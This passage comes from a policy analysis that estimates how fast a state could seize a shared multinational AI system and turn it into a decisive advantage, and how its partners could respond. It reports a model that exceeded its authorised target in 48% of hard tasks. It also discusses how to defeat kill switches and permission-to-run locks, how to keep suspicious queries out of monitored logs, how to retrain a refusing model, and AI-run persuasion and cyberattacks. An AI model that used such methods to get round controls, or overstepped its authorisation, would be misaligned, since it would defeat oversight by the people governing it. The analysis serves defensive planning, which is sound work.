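In the invented example, the holder has the captive system running free of the shared controls on day 70. The remaining 110 days are the longest stage of the breakout and the hardest to estimate. An engineer can check whether a model runs, but no similar test shows whether an advantage is decisive. The partners therefore have to decide what marks the end of this stage before they can estimate its length.

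### Where to stop the clock

Analysts of Iran's programme ended their breakout estimates at an amount of uranium that inspectors could measure. The nearest equivalent for AI is the moment when the holder can run the system unsupervised, which comes after 2 + 60 + 8 = 70 days. This is the easiest end point to define, but the partners haven't necessarily lost on day 70. They might still be able to cut off the site's supplies, bomb it, or overtake the holder with a system of their own.

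Breakout could instead count as complete when the holder's capability lead reaches a set length. A six-month lead would mean that the partners need six months to reach the holder's current level. Suppose that on day 70 the partners' best other system is five months behind the captive one, and the holder then progresses twice as fast as they do. Its lead grows by a month every month, so it reaches six months on day 100. If that other system were a year behind, the holder would have the required lead as soon as the captive system started up.

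Measuring until the partners can no longer reverse the lead gives the full 180 days. The table shows how much the choice of endpoint matters if the partners detect the seizure on day 10 and need 120 days to respond.

| The clock stops when | Breakout time | Warning time | Result for the partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder runs the system unsupervised | 70 days | 60 days | 60 days late |
| The holder has a six-month lead | 100 days | 90 days | 30 days late |
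| The partners can no longer reverse the lead | 180 days | 170 days | 50 days to spare |

The holder and the partners do the same things in all three rows. Reversibility is the best end point because it is what the partners care about. But nobody could recognize day 180 as the end point when it came, and its date depends on what the partners are able and willing to do. A country with nuclear missiles might be able to reverse a lead that Canada can't. Partners would be sensible to calculate the 70 days as well, because they lose their last technical hold over the system at that point.

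### What the holder still has to do

The holder could seek a decisive advantage through weapons and hacking, better AI, economic growth or political control at home. Each route requires some work that the system could do inside a data centre and some that it couldn't.

| Route | Depends mostly on thinking | Depends on factories, tests, deployment or consent |
|---|---|---|
| Military superiority | Designing weapons and sensors, planning attacks | Building and testing hardware, training forces to use it |
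| Cyber superiority | Finding flaws, writing attack software | Reaching isolated networks, exploiting the damage before the victim repairs it |
| Faster AI development | Inventing training methods, writing code | Running experiments and training on a limited number of chips |
| Economic growth | Designing robots and factories | Construction, mining, electricity, foreign suppliers |
| Political control at home | Making the system loyal to a small group, planning surveillance | Obedience from soldiers and officials until machines can replace them |

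AI would speed up thinking more than any other work, and thinking is also the hardest work for partners to see. They could spot a new factory in satellite pictures, but a new weapon could be designed without leaving any trace outside the building.

### Military and cyber superiority

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even a technologically powerful state can impose on others. The political scientist James Fearon makes the case in more detail in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection. He argues that to escape this check, a state would have to destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence.

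A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Fearon thinks this involves thousands of uncertain steps, with no way to rehearse the whole operation. For example, if 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that they all worked would be 37%. A summary of the Carnegie interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, adds that a strike that destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would still leave enough weapons to do vast damage.

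Greater intelligence wouldn't remove all of these obstacles. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AI can't know the choice before the order goes out. Defenders can also use decoys, or get round even a perfect missile shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country.

Replies to this argument mostly concern whether defenders could adapt fast enough. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then build the means for a first strike while others struggled to build countermeasures. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale likewise expects the attacker to improve its methods faster than the defender can adapt. He estimates a "breakout time" of two to five years once a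 state has a sufficient AI lead.

That estimate is for disarming a nuclear rival, but it is useful here because it comes from someone who takes the threat seriously. If the final stage of the example took two to five years instead of 110 days, breakout would take roughly 800 to 1,900 days. It would take longer if the holder didn't yet have a sufficient lead on day 70.

Faster science alone doesn't close this gap. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, giving navies capabilities by 2040 that were not otherwise expected until the end of the century. This would threaten missile submarines, which rely on being hard to find. But at that pace, 110 days yields only about three years of progress, and the holder would still have to build and deploy the sensors.

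So the sceptics have the stronger case about disarming a nuclear power within months. But their case is much weaker for partners without nuclear weapons. Of the eight founders besides the United States in MacAskill's plan, only Britain has nuclear weapons, and most of the others rely on American protection. Fearon accepts that AI could make armies more effective against countries without nuclear weapons, so his argument gives China far more reason than Japan to feel safe from the United States.

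A cyberattack could come sooner because the holder wouldn't have to build much. Fearon allows that a state could gain a great deal, "at least in the short run", if it could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling an opponent's command systems. He expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up by using force or overthrowing a government. Partners can prepare by keeping vital systems off outside networks and having backup communications. If they haven't prepared, a temporary failure at the right moment might stop them from responding to the seizure.

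A holder that gains a decisive advantage also might not use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and didn't conquer the world, which the summary of the Carnegie interview attributes to ethical, political and normative constraints. This is only partly reassuring, because a holder that has just seized a system from its own allies has already ignored some of those constraints.

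### Faster AI development

Better AI isn't a decisive advantage by itself, but it could speed up the other routes. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI able to do AI research could set off a runaway feedback loop, even without more chips. Training a system from scratch takes months, and testing new methods often requires a lot of computing, but they find possible ways around both obstacles.

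The training obstacle would matter in the example because a single run from scratch would take the 84 days calculated earlier, out of a total of 110. A holder that could improve the captive system without retraining it would avoid this delay.

Some people think a short lead would suffice. In AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China is only a few months behind the United States as superhuman AI approaches, yet the leading country by default gains a decisive technological and military advantage. One of the scenario's authors defends this view in a LessWrong discussion, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, arguing that if AI makes progress 100 times as fast as normal, a six-month lead is worth about 50 years of ordinary progress. The author thinks that over the last century even a 20-year lead in military technology might have let a country like Israel defeat one like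 the United States.

The multiplication is right, but it gives 50 years of progress only if everything speeds up equally. Design work might speed up that much, but construction probably wouldn't. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that new factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. A holder with 110 days couldn't build a new factory at those speeds. It would have to convert existing plants, which is what the AI 2027 author expects a leader to do.

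Armed forces are also slow to change. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls an American lead of a few months over Chinese models effectively meaningless militarily, because forces take years to absorb new AI. This describes present armies well, but it would be less reliable if the AI could run the new equipment itself. Even then, somebody would still have to make the equipment.

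Opinions also differ on how quickly others could copy the leader. The Modern War Institute at West Point says rivals can now replicate AI advances in months or even weeks because the ideas spread so easily. Partners in a shared system should be especially able to do this, since their own engineers may have helped build it. But they would lose access to new work once the holder expelled them. AI 2027 adds that leaks would become rarer once AIs did most of the research, because no people would know the secrets.

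Tom Davidson, arguing the other side, replies that AI should speed up copying as well as invention. The AI 2027 author agrees that it would if both sides had equally good AI, but has in mind a leader whose rivals have only humans or much weaker systems. Whether partners can keep up therefore depends heavily on what AI they still have after the seizure. The author's claim that a small country could pull ahead with a six-month lead also assumes no war or trade embargo, and partners who had just lost their system would be considering both.

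The author also puts the chance of a much faster path above 5% but below 50%. On this path, vastly superhuman AIs work out how to build microscopic machines, test the designs in existing laboratories and succeed within three months. Davidson agrees that the chance is above 5%. If they are right, partners can't rule out a final stage as short as 110 days, though the slower routes seem more likely to take years.

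### Outgrowing the other countries

A holder might also win without attacking anyone. Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies growing at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size forever. But once machines can do all the work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, and growth may speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson models this with the curve

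Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy grows faster. Take two economies with outputs of 60 and 40, and let k be 1/600 with time in years. They start out growing at 10% and 6.7% a year. After nine years their outputs are 600 and 100, and after 9.9 years they are 6,000 and about 118. The larger economy has gone from 60% of the total to 98%.

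The smaller countries can prevent this by trading with one another, because a trading bloc grows like a single large economy. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, though Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly lift it above half. He notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half, but an American government that had seized a shared system from its allies could hardly count on them to join its bloc.

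The holder would also need goods made abroad. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson thinks the holder might accept a temporary fall in output while it learned to do without foreign suppliers. In the LessWrong discussion, he points out that ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. The AI 2027 author answers that a superhuman AI could hack ASML, take it over or pay its suppliers to build rival machines. Some of these methods might work, but several still need the consent of people outside the holder's territory.

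Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to his argument. Companies in the leading country would want to sell their products abroad, where others could take them apart and copy them. To prevent this, their government would have to block many of those sales, which he thinks would take a large and well-coordinated effort.

Even if the holder managed all this, growth would be slow compared with a 110-day stage. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government data on what 402 industries buy from each other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could expand. It finds that output could double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays. But the first doubling of the whole economy would take several years, because few of the necessary robots and automated factories exist yet. Electricity generation alone would need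 about four years.

To go from a quarter of world output to half, the United States would have to triple its output while other countries' output stayed the same. To do that in 110 days, its output would have to double every 69 days. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, a 110-day head start would give the holder only about 23% more production than an equal rival. A two-year head start would give it four times the rival's production, a lead that is much harder to reverse.

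Other economists expect much slower growth. In a RAND growth model, AI agents might make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. With normal growth of 2% a year, the economy would then double about every 12 years. This is far slower than Binder's estimate, and no country has automated enough of its economy to test either one. But by both estimates, the economic route would take much longer than the 180 days.

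### Control at home

A breakout can also change who rules the holder's own country. In AI 2027, a small committee controls the project developing superhuman AI and could use loyal AIs to stay in power without heeding the law, the public or its former allies. Binder describes a slower version of this danger, in which full automation would let rulers do without the taxpayers and soldiers that governments have always needed. Oil revenue already lets some governments ignore their citizens in much the same way.

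A small group that had seized the site might need little more than access to the weights to make the system loyal to them. But the group would still need soldiers, officials and power-station workers to keep obeying until machines could do those jobs, and it would be vulnerable during that period.

Political control could help the holder keep a lead over other countries, though it wouldn't create one. Davidson thinks a small group that had staged a coup would be more likely than an ordinary government to block exports that let others copy its technology. The group could also order obedient AIs to enforce the ban. Partners relying on a parliament, a court or an election to reverse the seizure might lose that option long before the holder had any military superiority.

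### When the partners have equal systems

If the partners already run an identical system on their own soil, the seizure gives the holder sole control of one system but no capability lead. If the partners' copy keeps improving while the holder spends 70 days on the locks, the holder starts 70 days behind.

The outcome then depends largely on chips. If the holder had four times the partners' research compute, and this doubled its pace, as in Gan's model, it would gain a day on them every day. It would draw level on day 140 and have a six-month lead on day 320, compared with day 100 in the earlier calculation. With the same compute and equally good researchers, it would never catch up.

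The United States might well have the extra chips, because American companies own many outside any shared project. If the holder had fewer chips than its partners, its lead would probably not last. In the LessWrong discussion, the AI 2027 author imagined Israel six months ahead of the United States with less than a tenth of the compute, then withdrew the example because the extra compute would let the United States catch up quickly.

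Equal systems also help only if the partners can use them. If a kill switch stopped their machines and they needed 30 days longer than the holder to restart, the delay would hardly matter at today's pace of progress. But at 100 times that pace, it would equal about eight years of progress at today's rate.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional scenario in which three American companies are only a month apart. A Chinese competitor more than six months behind steals the leader's weights, and the leader's two rivals merge. The US president then forces the leader to sell most of its compute to the merged company. The scenario illustrates how theft, mergers and government orders can change the ranking faster than research does.

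Partners with equal systems would also be tempted to race. MIRI warns that countries with their own hardware may abandon an agreement to halt AI development if they aren't sure they can stop a country that breaks it. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that such competition leads developers to cut corners on safety. To keep the holder from a decisive advantage, the partners might therefore have to drop the controls they had set up the shared system to enforce.

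## Could the captive AI system shorten the time?

The example's 180-day figure is based on people doing the work at a fixed pace. But a system worth seizing can do research, write software and draft plans, so it might do some of the breakout's work. How much time this saves depends on when the holder can use the system.

### Before the seizure, behind the lock and afterwards

The holder is a member of the project, so before day 0 it can use the system with its partners' consent. Its engineers might ask for a review of chip security at the data centre, or a plan for running the site with half the staff, and keep the answers for a later seizure. This work counts as secret preparation if the partners miss its purpose. They could miss it even if they read every request, because a host state has good reasons to want both the review and the plan.

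Once the machines have shut down and only encrypted weights remain, nobody can run the system, so it can't help to unlock itself. The holder still has the answers it saved, and it can use another model. If its own companies build leading models, it can use one of those. Otherwise it can download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) and run it where nobody else can read the requests or cut off access.

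The UK's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a lag of about seven months on one simulated network attack. The holder might therefore have to attack the lock with AI that is about half a year out of date, which isn't much of a handicap.

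After unlocking the system, the holder can run as many copies as its chips allow, free of the shared controls. If the holder seizes the site while the system is running and nobody shuts the machines down, it may skip almost all of the locked period.

### How much time faster thinking would save

Suppose people do all the thinking during the 180 days. Of the 60 days for obtaining usable weights, 45 are spent on thinking work, such as studying the chip's design and writing attack software, and 15 on physical work on the machines. Of the 110 days for gaining a decisive advantage, 80 are spent on thinking and 30 on building, testing and deployment. Now suppose AI does the thinking five times faster. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

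If the holder has AI help only after unlocking the system, breakout takes

2 + 60 + 8 + (80/5 + 30) = 116 days

If another model also helps with the lock, it takes

2 + (45/5 + 15) + 8 + (80/5 + 30) = 80 days

And if AI could do all the thinking instantly at both stages, it would still take

2 + 15 + 8 + 30 = 55 days

Let F be the days of work that AI can't accelerate, T the days of thinking work and s the speed-up. Breakout time is then F + T/s, which never falls below F, however large s becomes. With AI help at both stages, F is 55 and T is 125, so breakout would take at least 55 days. The same rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, limits how much a program can gain from extra processors.

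| Speed of thinking work | Help only after unlocking | Help at both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 180 days | 180 days |
| 2 times faster | 140 days | 118 days |
| 5 times faster | 116 days | 80 days |
| 10 times faster | 108 days | 68 days |
| Instant | 100 days | 55 days |

If AI helps at both stages, a fivefold speed-up saves 100 days, and any further speed-up saves at most 25 more. The holder therefore doesn't need a superhuman system to finish before the partners, who complete their countermeasure on day 130 in the example. A speed-up of only 1.7 at both stages is enough, or about 2.7 if AI helps only after unlocking.

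If the holder secretly did all 125 days of thinking before the seizure, breakout would take the same minimum of 55 days, even without AI. But 125 days of secret work by a large team might leak. With the AI's fivefold speed-up, the same work would take 25 days and probably fewer people. The AI could therefore help the holder more through authorised use before the seizure than at either later stage. The main limit is that some questions about weapons or attacks on the partners would look suspicious in the logs, so the holder would have to save those for a model that nobody else monitors.

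### Breaking into computer networks

The factor of five is a guess, because tests of AI models mostly measure whether a model can finish a task, not how much it speeds up a whole project. The best evidence concerns attacks on computer networks, which a holder might use to find a flaw in the site's controls or steal a partner's key share.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. It builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and lets a model attack them without human help. One range requires 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI found that a newer version of the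 model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and completed another range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

These ranges were easier than a real target in some ways. Their designers had planted a route to the goal, and AISI notes that the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A later range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research, has stronger protection and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for the newer model and 11 out of 11 for the older one. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

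The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools or a human guiding the model might well improve them.

But the test also had weaknesses that favoured the models. Help Net Security reports that an error in the network's setup let them reach internal systems too easily, AISI had switched off some Windows protections, and the software lacked recent security updates. The machines had automated protection, but no security team was watching. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

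These caveats are more reassuring for some targets than for others. A holder trying to steal key shares from eight foreign governments would face security teams, which the test left out. At the captive site, the partners' staff would be gone, so the holder would face no security team and could set off as many alarms as it liked. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. That makes the test unrealistic for an ordinary criminal, but a holder with usable weights could remove the safeguards too.

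OpenAI treated this ability as dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the company was delaying GPT-6 Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. "Critical" is the highest level on OpenAI's own scale. The rating is the company's judgement of its own product, but AISI's later results are consistent with it.

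Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite". A lock designed to withstand a state should presumably be at least as hard to break as those challenges, though the partners couldn't count on models failing at that level for long.

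### Attacking the encryption

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged government agencies to upgrade their encryption, partly because of discoveries by AI companies. The agencies involved didn't say that anyone had broken encryption in current use. They said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

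Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The company and cryptographers who assessed the work said the approach could not be used to break either standard in practice. One cryptographer said using it would take far more computing power than anyone could realistically have (The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* summarises the cryptographers' comments).

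A discovery of this kind wouldn't help a holder with five of the six key shares it needs, because those shares reveal nothing about the key. The shares are more likely to be vulnerable in transit. If the project sends them between capitals over a network, it will probably protect them with public-key encryption, which does depend on problems that nobody has yet learned to solve quickly. The holder could record the messages and wait for a method of reading them. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data for this purpose. The partners could avoid this by delivering the shares by hand.

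### Opening sealed machines

AI would probably help least with the physical attack on the chips. In a software test, a model can fail repeatedly with little loss. An enclosure that wipes its secrets removes most of this advantage, because the holder loses a machine and perhaps days of preparation with each failure. A model could help plan the attack and interpret the measurements, but technicians would still have to cut, probe and wait for equipment.

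The example's split of 45 days of thinking and 15 of physical work may therefore be too generous to the holder. If only 15 of the 60 days were thinking work, the floor would rise to 85 days, and fivefold help at both stages would give

85 + (15 + 80)/5 = 104 days

This is 24 days more than with the original split. Doubling the AI's speed from five to ten times human speed saves only about 12 days in the original example. The partners would therefore learn more from finding out how much of the attack is thinking than from estimating the AI's speed precisely. If they hire engineers to attack a copy of the lock, the engineers can record how much of their time they spend thinking.

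### Winning over the key-holders

A holder that can't break the lock could try to persuade partners to hand over their key shares. Hours of skilled argument used to require skilled people, but AI now seems to argue better than they do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations between 6,923 participants and human or AI persuaders. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text.

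The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid to spend about eight hours preparing. They moved participants' views by 8.3 points on average, compared with a neutral conversation, and AI moved views 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

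The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

Of the participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, which may be the most relevant figure for a key-holder. If each of the holder's eight partners had the same chance of being won over, and they decided independently, the holder would have about a 32% chance of winning over at least the five it needs.

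This is almost certainly far too high. Participants in the study were paid strangers with nothing at stake, whereas an official with a key share acts on instructions, consults colleagues and knows that the person asking has just seized the site. The effect had also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were asked again five to ten months later. The partners could reduce the risk further by making key-holders meet in person before they use their shares, which would take away the AI system's advantage of speed and volume.

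Persuasion might help the holder more before the seizure. The holder could spend years arguing for a lower threshold of key shares or less frequent renewals of the system's permission to operate, and these requests would look like ordinary project business. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may depend on how often people talk to it, and they warn that whoever builds and controls a persuasive model can decide which positions it argues for. Officials in a shared project might consult the system every day, so a holder that managed to bias the system's answers could influence its partners much more often than the researchers could influence their participants.

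### Faster AI research

The largest block of thinking work in the example is the 80 days after unlocking. A constant fivefold speed-up would shorten it to 16 days, but a system that kept improving itself could become even faster during that time. That depends on whether it could keep improving with only the chips the holder had seized.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would speed up without any increase in outside inputs such as chips or researchers. In their model, people and AI together find better algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. The acceleration sustains itself if

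a + bc > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first, a, measures how existing algorithms affect the rate of finding new ones. It is usually below 1, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The elasticity b measures how AI's capability affects that rate, and c measures how better algorithms affect capability. If a were 0.4, b 0.8 and c 0.5, the total would be 0.8 and the growth rate would gradually fall. If b rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

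They test this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores how capable AI models are. They calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since the arrival of AI coding agents is 9%, so the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. They rely on reports of how much AI helps engineers and describe the uncertainty as vast. They find that the gain has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

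With a weak loop, the holder could still get its fivefold speed-up, but the factor wouldn't keep growing by itself. It might fall if research ran short of something AI can't replace. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments, data and human judgement as possible bottlenecks, and a holder that has just expelled its foreign engineers could quickly run short of human judgement. They also point out that AI might improve quickly at optimising AI research without improving as much at wider economic tasks, which would be less useful to a holder that needs military or economic power.

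The partners might not be able to tell from outside when the loop had become strong enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. If the number is 0.6, each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large in the next development cycle, so ten points of progress lead to six more, then 3.6, and so on, for an eventual total of 25. Above 1, the improvements grow from cycle to cycle. According to this model, a system can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1. Even above 1, the holder would gain little within the 110-day stage if each improvement required another 84-day training run.

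### When the system slows the holder down

The captive system could also lengthen the breakout by refusing to help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that when a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while the new model never did. If a shared system showed the same restraint, it might refuse to attack the partners' networks without proper authorisation.

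It is weak protection against a holder, though. The test, which OpenAI designed and ran itself, measures whether a model stays within the limits it is given, and after a seizure the holder sets those limits. To refuse at the right moment, the system would also have to recognise that its new operator has no right to give orders, and the holder could deceive it about that. Even if the system refuses, a holder with readable weights can retrain it.

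Suppose the system refuses at first and the holder needs 20 days to retrain it to comply. If AI helps only after unlocking, breakout would then take 136 days instead of 116, and the partners would finish six days before breakout instead of 14 days after it. If another model had also helped with the lock, breakout would take 100 days and the partners would still finish too late, by 30 days.

The system may also perform badly without its usual support. AISI notes that better tools and human guidance could improve its results, so a holder that loses the project's engineers, software and data connections may get much less from the same weights. Hasty retraining could do further damage. An outright refusal is obvious, but subtle mistakes in the system's designs could waste weeks before anybody notices. The partners shouldn't include such delays in their estimate unless they have tested for them,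 because they can't know how well the holder has rehearsed.

### How soon an estimate goes out of date

AISI is well placed to judge what AI can do, but its forecasts have been too low. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and two newer models then did much better than that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI also spent five months building a cybersecurity test called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try.

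A single new version can greatly shorten breakout time. The median Zero Energy run took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newer model was about 2.8 times as fast. Suppose the partners estimated a breakout time of about 118 days, based on a model that doubles the speed of thinking work at both stages. If its successor did all such work 2.8 times as fast as that model, breakout would take about 78 days, 40 fewer than they estimated. One cyber test can't show that the new model speeds up all other thinking work by the same amount, but the partners would take a large risk by assuming that it doesn't.

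The NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. An estimate of breakout time may go out of date within a few months. The success rate AISI measured on the 32-step range doubled between April and May with a new version of the same model. The partners should therefore repeat the estimate whenever the holder gets access to a better model, whether a new version of the shared system, a commercial product or an open-weight release.

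Later updates would matter less. Another 2.8-fold speed-up would only reduce the 78 days to about 63, because most of the remaining time would be physical work. The 55-day floor doesn't depend on how fast a model runs, so an estimate of it should stay valid longer, at least until robots or better tools speed up the physical steps. The holder can lower the floor in advance by stockpiling equipment and training technicians. But those preparations take space, money and people, so the partners are more likely to notice them than a few weeks of private work with an AI model.

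## How much breakout time do the partners need?

The partners need enough breakout time to notice the seizure, agree on a response and carry it out before the holder's advantage becomes decisive. In the invented example, they have needed 120 days after detection to decide and act. Suppose better plans cut this to 90 days, with 60 to decide and 30 to act. They still detect the seizure on day 10, so they finish on day 100.

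The table compares this with the breakout times calculated earlier. The two AI cases assume that AI does the thinking work five times as fast as people.

| Case | Breakout time | Partners' margin | Latest useful day for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 180 days | 80 days | Day 90 |
| Secret preparation | 140 days | 40 days | Day 50 |
| AI helps after unlocking | 116 days | 16 days | Day 26 |
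| AI helps at both stages | 80 days | −20 days | 10 days before the seizure |

The last column is breakout time minus the 90 days that the partners need after detection. In the bottom row, better surveillance of the site can't give them enough time. Even if they saw the soldiers arrive on day 0, they would finish on day 90, 10 days too late.

A margin of 16 days is also less safe than it looks, because the partners can't count on detecting the seizure on day 10. Suppose detection takes 10 days on average and has the same chance of happening each day until it does. The chance that it comes too late is e^(−d/10), where d is the last day on which detection would still be useful. That is about 1 in 8,000 in the base case and 1 in 150 after secret preparation, but 1 in 13 if AI helps after unlocking.

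So these partners need at least 100 days of breakout time, plus a margin for bad luck, and slower partners need more. Negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time to be a year so that there would be time for sanctions to fail before anyone used force.

### Sixty days to decide

The partners spend 60 of the 100 days deciding, and they could shorten this step without inventing anything. If they agreed in advance how to respond to a seizure, and so decided in 10 days, they would finish on day 50, with 30 days to spare even in the fastest case in the table.

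A draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), shows what short deadlines might look like. It proposes a halt to advanced AI development, led by the United States and China. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and the draft's commentary says even five may be too long. If the treaty's Executive Council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours.

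The weak point comes before those 24 hours, because the council can call an inspection only by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own site. The partners in a shared AI system would have the same problem if the holder could vote on their response, so they should exclude the holder from any decision about its own conduct.

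In an emergency, the draft lets a member act alone, including by force, if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The council reviews the action. This saves weeks of argument, but it also lets one nervous government act on a mistake. The partners could reduce that danger by having separate rules for reversible and irreversible measures. A small group of duty officers might have the power to suspend the system for a week, which would cost money if the alarm were false. Governments would still decide whether to destroy anything.

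Few proposals require a response within hours. In *Part III* of the flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a country that breaks the rules on a large scale and gains a decisive advantage before anyone can react. If the others could check compliance almost in real time, the country might have only hours to do this, and in April 2025 they did not find it plausible that a country could succeed that quickly. AI has advanced a lot since then, so the partners would be wise to reconsider that judgement with each new generation of models.

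### What still works on day 100

The 80-day margin in the base case assumes that the partners' chosen response still works on day 100, but several responses would have stopped working by then.

| Response | Last day it works well in the base case | What changes after that |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch that needs an outside signal | Day 2 at the latest | The holder controls the site's connections |
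| Destroying the machines before the holder can read the weights | Day 62 | The holder can make usable copies |
| Refusing permission to run | Day 70 | The system runs without the shared controls |
| Restarting the partners' own development | Some time before day 180 | The holder's lead becomes too large to close |
| Stopping deliveries of new chips | No fixed day | The effect builds up over many months |
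| Sanctions | No fixed day | The effect may take more than a year |

The partners detect the seizure on day 10. They then have 52 days to destroy the machines while the weights are still locked, but they take 60 days just to decide.

A kill switch has the earliest deadline, because the holder can defeat one that relies on an outside signal by cutting the site's cables. In the example, the holder controls the building for eight days before the partners notice. Chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission to run would be safer. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest both switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips and locks that need continuing approval from several countries. They also mention moving important machines to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if a member left. For a shared AI system, that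 would mean choosing a host too weak to resist its partners, although a weak host might also struggle to defend the site against outsiders.

Aarne and Petrie describe two ways a member could abuse the system of permission to run, depending on who has to sign. If one signature is enough to extend permission, the holder can secretly sign for its own machines. If every member must sign, a holder that has already freed its own chips can refuse to sign and so shut down everyone else's. The six-of-nine threshold suggested earlier for rule changes would prevent both abuses. The partners would also want a separate licence for each device, so that they could let the holder's licences lapse while renewing their own.

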